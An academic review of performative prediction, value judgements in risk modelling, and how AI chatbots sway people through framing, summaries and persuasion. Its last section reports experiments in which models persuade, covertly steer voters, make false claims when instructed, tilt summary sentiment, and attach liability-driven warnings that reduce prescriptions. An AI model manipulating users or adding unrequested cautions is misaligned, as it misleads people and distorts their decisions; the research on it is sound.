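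This predictor's forecasts were keeping the probability near one half. Perdomo points out that somebody who saw only its record would miss this influence, as with the traffic app. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, had already found that stable models can be far from optimal.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as forecast them accurately. That follows if the goal is low error, but low error doesn't determine which outcome to steer towards. If the forecast determines whether a pupil graduates, forecasts of 0% and 100% can be equally accurate, but the pupil graduates only under the second.

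### Patients who die as predicted

The way hospital staff respond to a model's predictions can make a harmful model look accurate or a helpful one look useless. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, contrasts a model that predicts death with one that predicts whether a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk of death is high, so that the patient dies. When the second model predicts a high risk, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

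A hypothetical example shows what happens to the accuracy statistics. Suppose a hospital gives intensive treatment to 200 patients, of whom 100 are frail. Sixty of the frail patients die, as do 20 of the other 100. A model trained on these records predicts a 60% risk of death for frail patients and 20% for the rest. The hospital then stops intensive treatment for anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, and 80 of the next 100 frail patients die.

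Researchers often judge such models by discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counted as half. The change in treatment based on the model caused 20 extra deaths among patients it had marked as high risk, so its discrimination improved from 0.71 to 0.80.

A calibration check would detect the error at first, since the model predicted that 60% of patients would die and 80% did. The usual response is to retrain the model. The new model predicts 80%, doctors continue to withhold treatment, and 80% die. The model is now stable and perfectly calibrated, but nothing in the records from this period shows that 20 of those patients would have lived with the old treatment.

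The readmission model has the opposite problem. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 40% risk and another 100 a 10% risk, and home visits bring the first group's rate down to 10%. The model's discrimination falls from 0.70 to 0.50, no better than chance, because the visits worked. If the hospital retrains the model on the new data, it stops flagging anyone, the visits end and the first group's readmission rate returns to 40%. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) describes the same paradox in schools, where warnings about at-risk pupils appear inaccurate if they lead to help that succeeds.

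A hospital might respond by requiring a model to be calibrated on data from both before and after its introduction. With the same mix of patients, a model can meet that standard only if the death rate at each level of predicted risk is the same in both periods. The model then either had no effect on survival or had effects that cancelled out within each risk group. The standard would therefore exclude a model that saved lives as well as the lethal one.

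To tell the two models apart, the hospital needs to know what would have happened under different treatment. A trial that randomly assigns some wards to use the model would show whether more patients died in those wards than in the others. Accuracy statistics collected after deployment can't show this.

### Separating influence from foresight

The general framework allows a model to change anything about the data, which makes the effects very hard to learn. Kim and Perdomo study a narrower case called outcome performativity, in which a prediction can change a person's outcome but not the facts the prediction was based on. A pupil's risk score may affect whether she graduates, but it can't change last year's test results. The case excludes people who alter their behaviour to get a better score, such as borrowers who rearrange their finances.

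With this restriction, each outcome has a fixed probability for a given person and prediction or decision. Kim and Perdomo prove that a single model of these probabilities can provide decision rules for many objectives, each nearly as good as the best in a chosen set of alternatives. A school could use the same model to forecast graduation accurately or to maximise the number of students who graduate. Like a conditional forecast, the model gives the probability of each outcome under each option, and somebody else has to choose the objective. Their algorithm for learning the model requires data in which the school assigned decisions at random.

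Few organisations have such data. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when ordinary records are enough to estimate the expected outcome for a person with features *x* if someone set her prediction to *ŷ*, written E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(*Ŷ* = *ŷ*)]. This is hard because most models give the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so the records never show what would have happened to one of those people with a different prediction.

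At the stable point in the loan example, the bank observes that 76.7% of people with steady jobs repay and 23.3% of the others do. It would observe the same figures if *μ* were 0.267 and *ε* were zero, meaning that predictions had no influence. The bank can't distinguish these cases using data from one stable model, but it could using its older records. When its prediction for people with steady jobs rose from 50% to 70%, their repayment rate rose from 70% to 75%. The repayment rate rose a quarter as much as the prediction, which gives an *ε* of 0.25, assuming that nothing else in the economy changed between the two rounds.

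Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which records from a single model can be enough. All three require the organisation to store the predictions as well as the outcomes.

The simplest is randomness. If a model adds random noise to its predictions, perhaps to protect privacy, similar people receive different predictions and an analyst can compare them. A lender could in principle add noise deliberately, but that would mean setting interest rates partly at random, which the paper says regulation currently prevents.

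The second is a model more complicated than the world it predicts. Suppose that without the model, each missed payment would raise the risk of default by the same amount, but the model's score bends at four missed payments. If the default rate also bends there, the score probably caused it.

The third is a prediction that comes in categories, such as "high" and "low" risk. An analyst can compare people just on either side of the cutoff between two categories, as researchers did with Wisconsin's dropout warnings. This measures the prediction's effect only near the cutoff, unless the effect is the same whatever the person's features.

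Mendler-Dünner and her colleagues tested these ideas by adding simulated effects of predictions to census data. The methods recovered the effects when the conditions held, but the test can't show how often those conditions hold in real lending or education. The paper recommends using such estimates to make small updates to a model rather than to replace it completely.

The same paper suggests that predictions may have no performative effect if a model is "solely used for descriptive purposes". This is plausible if nobody affected by the outcome acts on the description. Descriptive wording doesn't guarantee that a prediction has no effect. The bank's 76.7% is purely descriptive, but it changes repayment through the interest rate. The paper adds that people who build models can't control how strong the effect is, so it treats any prediction as potentially performative.

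### What the basic framework leaves out

According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), the world in the basic framework reacts to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. But a borrower who defaulted last year because of high interest has a worse record this year, even if the bank has since switched to a more lenient model. Researchers have extended the framework to cover such cases, though the results depend on further assumptions about how people's circumstances change.

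Kehrenberg and colleagues also explain why the optimal model is usually much harder to find than the stable one. Retraining alone can lead to a stable model, but a company looking for the optimal one has to learn how people would react to many models it hasn't used. For a bank, this would include giving people expensive loans to see whether they default.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework also lacks a baseline in which nobody deploys a model. The framework compares deployed models only with one another, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. In the hospital example, a comparison with that baseline would reveal the 20 deaths.

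The results also depend on how people are assumed to behave. A common assumption is that everyone knows the model and changes their features whenever they would gain on balance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that if even a small share of people behave differently, there may be no stable model. They also report that, compared with a broad class of alternative assumptions, this one leads to optimal rules that place the largest burden on the people being scored.

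A company may also learn from people who aren't typical. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose existing users react to its predictions and supply the data used to improve it. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the app looks accurate until it expands beyond them. They prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, although retraining on the distorted data can sometimes improve the guarantees.

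De Unánue and Sobrino object to treating performativity as a technical problem with an equilibrium as its solution. They want institutions to keep examining what a deployed system does. The stable mortality model supports their view, since it had reached an equilibrium and a hospital that stopped examining it at that point would go on losing patients. But the mathematics explains why the hospital's accuracy checks would miss the deaths, so it is useful to an institution that wants to keep examining its system.

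### How far a company could move people

As with the traffic app, the strength of the effect depends on how many people a prediction reaches. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this strength. Let *z*(*u*) be the data of person *u* at present and *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) the data she would have if the company took action *f*, such as changing its model. The company's performative power is the largest average change it could cause:

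*P* = sup<sub>*f*</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*u*</sub> E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))],

where *n* is the number of people, "dist" measures the size of a change and "sup" picks out the most influential of the available actions.

Suppose the bank uses its stable model and we count changes in people's chance of repaying. The bank could change those chances most by predicting 0% for everyone with a steady job and 100% for everyone else. That would move each applicant's chance by about 19 percentage points, so *P* is about 0.19. The bank would presumably never do this, but *P* measures how much it could change outcomes, not how much it is likely to. *P* would be much lower if we considered only small updates to the model, so an investigator has to justify which actions to include.

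Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits what a company can gain by steering. A company with no such power can do no better than fit its model to existing data, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat. In their model of a market, a monopoly has the most power, and being able to personalise predictions increases that power. Two companies that offer perfectly interchangeable services have none, because customers can leave instead of adapting. Real services are rarely so interchangeable, and a borrower can't escape her credit file by changing banks if every bank uses it.

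Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for online search. Their browser extension, PowerMeter, made subtle random changes to the arrangement of participants' search results, so differences in clicks showed the effect of position rather than website quality. They analysed tens of thousands of clicks. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, consistently moving the first result down could distort its traffic by as much as 66%.

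The case study was the European Commission's action against Google for favouring its own comparison shopping service. To estimate Google's power over a rival's total search traffic, the researchers combined the 66% effect measured in the experiment for first place with three assumptions. They assumed that 80% of the rival's search visitors come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the rival is among the top two results, and that the effect is a fifth smaller than measured, to allow for time spent in second place. Under these assumptions, Google could influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of that traffic. The assumed 80% share from Google is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, which put Google's share of visits to such services in Europe at up to 82% in 2012.

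The participants in *An engine not a camera* had installed a research extension, so they may not search like everyone else. A website that stayed lower in the results for months might also lose more or fewer visitors than websites lost in the experiment. But the comparison is unusually clean because it is between two orders of results, so the researchers didn't have to guess what people would have done without a search engine.

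## Does producing a description already require value judgements?

Even a score that influences nobody may not be value-neutral, because its makers may have needed value judgements to produce it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether researchers can avoid such judgements, and the makers of risk scores now face a version of this dispute.

### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who certifies that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should be much surer than someone who certifies a batch of belt buckles. Philosophers call the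 risk of error in accepting a claim inductive risk. Rudner didn't rest his argument on scientists' choice of problems or their personal biases, because opponents could reply that the choice comes before the science and that bias is a failure to do it properly.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it 99.9% likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child, so neither accepting nor rejecting the batch as safe would suit both of them. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey's solution was to give both of them the probability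 and let each decide. Credit agencies take a similar position when they supply a score and leave the bank to choose the cut-off.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, which again means judging that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that difficulties like the one Rudner raised might be fatal to his own view, but he didn't think they could save Rudner's.

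Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, sides with Rudner. She argues that when scientists estimate their uncertainty, they only push the value judgement back one level, where it is harder to see. She also finds such judgements in the raw data. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer they showed. Counting doubtful slides as tumours risks needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks leaving people exposed to a carcinogen. Officials in Maine used an industry-sponsored re-examination to weaken water-quality standards.

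A follower of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists to report the doubtful slides separately. If 5 slides out of 50 clearly show tumours and another 4 are doubtful, the pathologists can report a rate between 10% and 18% and let the regulator decide how cautious to be. Someone still has to decide which slides are doubtful, but the laboratory no longer has to decide which of the regulator's two possible mistakes to risk. This isn't always practical. Douglas points out that epidemiologists often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and that nobody knows the error rates well enough to carry them through to the final result.

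Jeffrey's answer to Rudner is plausible for beliefs, since a person can be 70% confident of something without first accepting a claim about her own confidence. It is less convincing for published figures. Suppose two models fit a credit agency's data equally well, but one gives an applicant an 18% risk of default and the other gives 22%. If the bank refuses anyone above 20%, the agency's choice of model determines whether the applicant gets the loan. The agency can't avoid this choice by saying it only reports probabilities, though it could publish both numbers.

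Rudner and Douglas have therefore shown that people who publish a figure must decide when it is good enough to publish, and that the consequences of a mistake are relevant to that decision, but not that the agency must also decide who deserves a loan. Two banks with different cut-offs can use the same 18%, which is the advantage Jeffrey saw in reporting probabilities. The argument also doesn't justify adjusting a figure to get the result an agency prefers. Rudner wanted scientists to make their value judgements consciously and precisely, because he thought that unnoticed judgements leave part of the scientific method out of control.

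The form of a report can require a judgement too. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the criticism of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion, partly by considering the form in which scientists must report results to policymakers. For instance, an adviser who may only write "low", "medium" or "high" has to choose one of these for a risk of 19%, and could reasonably consider what readers will do when they see "high".

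### Predicting cost instead of illness

Inductive risk concerns mistakes, but an accurate model can still contain a questionable value judgement, because its makers have to choose a target, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied commercial software that health systems used in choosing which patients with complex needs would get extra help. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7%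 to 46.5%.

The software's makers trained it to predict costs. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, it did so equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who only compared predicted with actual costs would have found no bias. The numbers come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, and may differ elsewhere.

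A hospital that has decided to help its sickest patients still has to decide what "sickest" means, even if using cost to measure sickness was arguably a factual mistake and not a value judgement. A patient with five stable chronic conditions would rank high if the target were the number of conditions, but perhaps low if it were avoidable costs. Total cost is a bad measure of sickness, but it is the right target for an insurer planning next year's budget. Another assumption, identified in slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Someone with a terminal illness may need a great deal of care but gain little from a programme meant to prevent emergencies. The hospital cannot decide from data alone whether to give priority to need or to benefit.

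A good target for prediction may also be a poor guide to what would help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu et al., 2024) gives the example of a school that can offer pupils either tutoring or financial aid. Midterm grades may predict graduation very well, but the school would learn more about which kind of help a pupil needs from a diagnostic test or a survey about part-time jobs. In the paper's mathematical model, predicting the outcome is generally not the best basis for choosing an action, unless a single action would help everyone who would otherwise fail. A school that spends money on predicting graduation may therefore have less to spend on finding out why pupils drop out.

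### What usually happens and what would happen

Developers also have to choose what a prediction assumes about the decision it will inform. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. To its makers' surprise, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well.

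Suppose 5% of these patients die with intensive care, 25% die without it, and 95% receive it. The model correctly predicts that 6% will die. A doctor who sends such a patient home because of this prediction raises the patient's risk of death to 25%.

If *Y*<sub>1</sub> is the outcome with treatment, *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the outcome without it, and *D* is 1 for patients who get treatment and 0 for the rest, an ordinary forecast estimates

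*Y* = *Y*<sub>1</sub>*D* + *Y*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *D*).

This mixes facts about the patient with facts about what hospitals usually do. Zezulka and Genin recommend estimating *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>0</sub> separately, which amounts to a conditional forecast. They call a prediction decision-supportive if it lets someone evaluate the options by her own goals, and discourse-supportive if it lets everyone in a debate evaluate the options by their own goals and by each other's.

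Suppose two caseworkers at an employment office have one training place left. One wants to help whoever is worst off, and the other wants to prevent as much unemployment as possible. They know that Anna has an 80% risk of long-term unemployment and Ben has a 50% risk. The second caseworker may think training won't help Anna and choose Ben. If they then learn that training would reduce Anna's risk to 50% and Ben's to 45%, both should choose Anna. If training would only reduce Anna's risk to 78%, they would still disagree, but they would know they disagreed about priorities rather than facts. In an earlier study of Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that training tended to work better for high-risk workers. Giving those workers priority would have narrowed the gap between men and women without increasing long-term unemployment overall.

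Zezulka and Genin also argue that inductive risk is the wrong tool for this problem. If the office denies training to people because they are at high risk, and they stay unemployed as a result, the forecast was correct. As in the stable mortality model, there is no error whose harm anyone could weigh. While the office is still debating its policy, a statistician also can't know which errors would be worse. Overestimating a woman's risk would lose her a training place if the office turns away high-risk workers, but could get her one if it prioritizes them.

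The argument is convincing when the decision changes the outcome, but an ordinary forecast is enough when it doesn't. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella won't affect the weather.

Predicting the outcome under each option is also harder, because it requires a randomised trial or strong assumptions, and past data provide little information about options that nobody has tried. Like other conditional forecasts, the estimates may be wrong if the prediction changes an option's effect. For example, doctors might take less care of a patient who is expected to do well. Even with perfect estimates, someone has to choose which options and outcomes to include.

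### The case for separate roles

One can accept all of this and still treat prediction and decision as separate jobs, as Scantamburlo and colleagues do. The decision-maker chooses the outcome to predict, the groups to protect, the measure of fairness and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. The prediction-modeller supplies probabilities that match how often the outcome occurs, and reports how well the model performs. If the decision-maker wants to treat groups fairly, the modeller must also show that the probabilities match the outcome rates in each group, and report how risk is distributed within each group.

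This division has advantages. Whether a score leads to fair decisions depends on how a bank uses it, which modellers often don't know and may have no authority to judge. The division also prevents a model's makers from quietly imposing their own values.

Zezulka and Genin give an invented example of what could go wrong when modellers adjust risk labels to influence decisions. The modellers want more women in the Austrian city of Graz to get training. They know that caseworkers there favour people at moderate risk, so they label more women as moderate risk. The caseworkers eventually notice that the figures have shifted, suspect that the true risks are higher than the labels indicate, and start reserving training places for people labelled low risk, who are more often men.

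Scantamburlo and colleagues can also explain what went wrong with the healthcare software. They hold the decision-maker responsible for the target, so a hospital that wants to find the sickest patients has to ask for a prediction of illness. If it asks for a prediction of costs instead, it can't blame the modeller who predicts them accurately.

However, their own mathematics requires more than an ordinary forecast. They define the expected value of a decision *D* as

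E(*U*(*D*)) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*Y* = *y* | *D*) · *U*(*Y* = *y* | *D*),

where *U* is the value of an outcome to the decision-maker. The probability of each outcome depends on the decision. A bank that only approves or refuses loans at a fixed interest rate can manage with one probability, the chance of repayment if it lends. A judge who is choosing between release and detention needs one for each. A modeller who supplies only one hasn't done the job that the separation of roles assigns to modellers.

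### The case against relying on the separation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important systems and tested each against seven objections. Three of the objections are that the target differs from what people care about, that the training data come from a different population, and that social outcomes are hard to predict. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless those who develop and use them can justify them, whereas at present critics usually have to prove that a system is harmful.

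Partial evidence of a fault doesn't prove that a system is worse than human judgement, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is inaccurate, biased and costly. They also criticise the whole system, including the decisions, so Scantamburlo and colleagues could accept many of their objections. But the objections about prediction targets and training data apply to the prediction itself, before any judge or bank has used it.

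In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) argue that developers of criminal risk scores have a duty to consider how the scores may shape what happens. They imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record who receives a high risk score after a drug arrest. Because of the score, a judge sends him to prison instead of giving him probation. He joins a gang there for protection, and after his release he kills a man. The prediction came true because of the prison sentence, but a developer who compares old scores with later crimes would count the prediction as a success.

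A Wisconsin judge sentencing Eric Loomis cited a high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, among the reasons for ruling out probation. The court later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should have asked whether a different score would have changed the sentence. As with loans, the decision may be the same without the score but very different with another score.

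Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want developers to predict reoffending separately for prison, probation and other sentences, and to be accountable for harm that results if they don't. They don't call for a ban on predictive models. A judge's private belief that someone is dangerous can also be self-fulfilling, and a hunch is much harder to examine than a model.

### One pretrial score

Suppose a county buys a risk assessment tool, and the tool estimates that a defendant awaiting trial has a 30% risk of reoffending within two years. The judge has to decide whether to release the defendant or detain her until the trial.

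The tool's makers can't observe crimes directly, so they train it on arrests. Suppose this defendant and a male defendant each have a 40% chance of committing a crime, but the police arrest three-quarters of offenders in her neighbourhood and half in his. A model that predicts arrests perfectly gives her 30% and him 20%. A judge who detains everyone above 25% will jail her and release him. The judge can't correct this by moving the cut-off, because the scores don't show that the two are equally likely to offend.

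The county bought a finished product whose target the developer had already chosen. This is a problem for the view that the roles are separate, which implies that the county should have specified a better target. Developers also choose the training data before a customer buys the tool. Wang and colleagues report that the makers of the Public Safety Assessment used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detain too many people. Criticising this mismatch doesn't require a theory of value judgements, since Scantamburlo and colleagues already require probabilities that are accurate for the people concerned.

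The developer has also chosen a period and an assumption about what the judge will do. Suppose these are the defendant's true risks:

| Period | If released | If detained until trial |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 15% | Close to 0% |
| Within two years | 30% | 36% |

Detention prevents nearly all crime outside the jail until the trial, but it makes the defendant more likely to offend later, perhaps because she loses her job. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies that found such effects even after short periods of pretrial detention. A developer who publishes only the top row gives the judge a reason to detain her, and publishing only the bottom row gives the judge a reason to release her, even though every number in the table is accurate and none is a recommendation. Publishing only the 30% is worse, because a judge may take it as a reason to detain her when detention would raise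 that risk.

The defenders of separate roles are right that judges and legislators still have to decide how much crime a court must expect to prevent before it may jail someone who hasn't been convicted. The table doesn't include that threshold. If the developer provides all four figures and explains that they are based on arrests, and the judge then detains everyone whose risk is above 10%, the judge is mainly to blame.

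A developer that provides only the label "high risk" can't defend itself in the same way, because it can foresee that some judges will respond to the label. Douglas argues that we normally hold people responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, and that scientists could be exempt only if truth outweighed every other value or if someone else could take over the responsibility. In this case, the judge can't take over the responsibility because she doesn't know which target, period and assumptions the developer chose.

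Requiring an exact prediction for every possible sentence would be too demanding. Judges detain people partly for reasons that never enter the records, so the effect of detention is hard to separate from the differences between people they detain and people they release. But a developer who can't estimate that effect can say so beside the 30%, and can explain that the figure is based on arrests and applies only if the person is released. The judge would then know that it isn't an estimate of what detention would do.

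## How do AI advisors influence people by informing them?

A chatbot's answer may run to several hundred words, so it involves many more choices than a risk score with a one-sentence explanation of what it covers. Even if someone asks only for facts, those choices include which facts to give, their order and wording, what to compare them with, and how much confidence to express. Any of these choices can affect what the reader does next.

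### Two accurate answers about one pill

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a pill that prevents heart attacks, and says she wants facts and no advice. Of every 100 people like her who don't take it, 10 will have a heart attack in the next ten years and 4 will get muscle pain. Of every 100 who do take it, 7 will have a heart attack and 6 will get muscle pain. Either of these answers would be accurate:

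- The pill cuts the risk of a heart attack by 30%. Two more people in every 100 get muscle pain.
- The pill raises the risk of muscle pain by 50%. Three fewer people in every 100 have a heart attack.

The first answer gives the benefit as a proportion and the harm as a count, which makes the benefit look large. The second does the reverse. Each answer also starts with the effect it makes look larger. Some people would probably take the pill after reading the first answer and refuse it after reading the second.

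Giving all four numbers would remove this mismatch, but the advisor would still have other choices to make. If the benefit builds up evenly, the pill prevents about 3 heart attacks per 1,000 people in the first year, so a one-year figure would make the benefit look small. Both answers compare the pill with doing nothing, not with regular exercise, and neither mentions deaths. "Cuts the risk" also sounds more certain than "cut the risk in trials of mostly older people", though both could be true.

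This can happen without anyone intending it. A developer who trains a model to be careful about medicines might get the second answer without ever thinking about this pill. Colorado's exclusion for consumer chatbots depends on marketing and terms of use, so it doesn't distinguish between the two answers.

### Persuading people with facts

The best evidence on how selected facts can influence people comes from experiments in which researchers told models to persuade. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying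 facts and evidence.

Supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy, moving people's views by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Strategies that produced more claims may also have differed in other ways, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the number of facts was responsible. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about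 a minute and a half. The researchers then coached the debaters and limited an AI to messages of about 51 words, sent at human speed. These limits reduced the AI's advantage over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero. Because the limits changed both length and speed, the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from giving more information and how much from replying faster.

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims passed a fact-check, although the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to rely on facts. The share of accurate claims from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Requiring every statement to be true would therefore probably leave much of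 the models' influence in place.

These experiments may overstate AI's influence in ordinary life. The participants were paid, and the researchers doubted that people would otherwise choose to have such long political discussions. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested more ordinary use with 4,423 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They used a chatbot for eight weeks and earned money for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The chatbot's covert persuasion had little effect on their political views, presumably because most people had little interest in discussing elections with it.

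A change of view is also not evidence of manipulation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that 4,088 conversations with language models shifted people's beliefs in a similar way to deliberative polls, in which citizens study an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions. Anyone who thinks deliberative polls improve public opinion therefore has some reason to welcome this kind of influence.

### Summaries that change the tone

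A summary can change how its subject looks, even though most people who ask for one aren't expecting an argument. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model then labelled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26% of cases. In 10% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer in content to the first third of the source than to the middle third.

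Most of these changes were mild. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the most common change for product reviews was from positive to neutral. Between 1.6% and 4% of the summaries, depending on the model, turned a positive review negative or a negative one positive.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment testing whether changes in tone affect readers. The researchers picked extreme examples and had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summary and 52% after reading the original. The university and the paper's abstract both describe this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, people were 62% more likely to say they would buy. Writers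 who summarise an experiment on framing must also choose between absolute and relative figures, like the chatbot describing the pill.

The examples were extreme, so an ordinary summary would have a far smaller effect than 32 points. If 2% of summaries turned a negative review positive and each had this effect, they would raise average willingness to buy by about 0.6 points. Milder changes might add to that or partly cancel it.

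The measurements also assume that a good summary keeps the tone of the original and covers all its parts equally. The academic who oversaw the peer review of Alessa and colleagues' paper accepted this for the tone of product reviews but not for the coverage of interviews, because if every part mattered equally there would be no point in summarising. The criticism is fair, since a summary that concentrates on the beginning may be biased, or the important news may have come first. The models were also small or old by current standards, although two newer ones that the researchers added at the reviewers' request changed the tone more often, in 42% and 46% of news interviews.

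It is unclear whether AI summaries lean in a consistent direction. Quan and Shen, in *Soft Deception by Design*, conclude that AI summaries of consumer reviews systematically inflate their sentiment, especially where reviews are few. In Alessa and colleagues' data, however, models more often toned down praise. Holtz, in *Information Disclosure and AI*, notes that Quan and Shen tested one summarisation model on one set of TripAdvisor reviews, and calls their claim overly broad.

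*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,004 people saw imitation search results on disputed health topics. Each page had an AI summary of the benefits, an AI summary of the harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, either kind moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction of its content. The summary of harms also changed people's stated intentions and policy support by slightly over a fifth of a standard deviation, but the summary of benefits had no clear effect on either. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle made a small difference to attitudes and no detectable difference to intentions or policy support.

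### Decisions with something at stake

People can say they would buy a radio without having to buy it, so trials with real decisions are more informative. In one of the largest, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese public hospital access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The trial covered over 10,000 outpatient visits. The chatbot attached warnings, such as those about side effects, to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation about 95% of the time.

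Offering access to the chatbot reduced the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share of visits that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients used the chatbot. If the offer affected only those patients, using the chatbot reduced the share of them who got a prescription by about 27 points.

The rise in testing doesn't show what information alone can do, because the chatbot recommended tests. The fall in prescriptions is closer to the pill example, since it followed warnings about medicines, but the same conversations could contain both warnings and test recommendations. Chen and colleagues attribute the warnings to developers' fear of legal liability. That is plausible because OpenAI's guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal harm among their aims. But doctors have their own reasons to be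 careful with antibiotics, and the trial didn't compare cautious and less cautious chatbots.

The influence was also limited. Doctors who saw patients with chatbot access didn't treat their other patients differently. In the following months, the effect on patients' prescriptions faded, but a smaller effect on testing remained.

In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues tested review summaries on 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales website, where the average price was about $62,000. Some users saw each car's strengths and weaknesses, and others saw only its strengths. Leaving out the weaknesses raised requests for a dealer consultation from 2.5% to 2.7% of the cars people viewed, but had no clear effect on purchases.

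Accurately labelling the summary as AI-generated seems to have changed more purchases than removing half its content. About 22,000 users saw an unlabelled summary of strengths and weaknesses, and they made 70 purchases. A similar number saw the same kind of summary marked "AI-Generated", and they made 38 purchases, even though they asked for more consultations. The researchers suggest that people believed an AI had processed every review and so took the weaknesses more seriously. With so few purchases, the size of the effect is uncertain.

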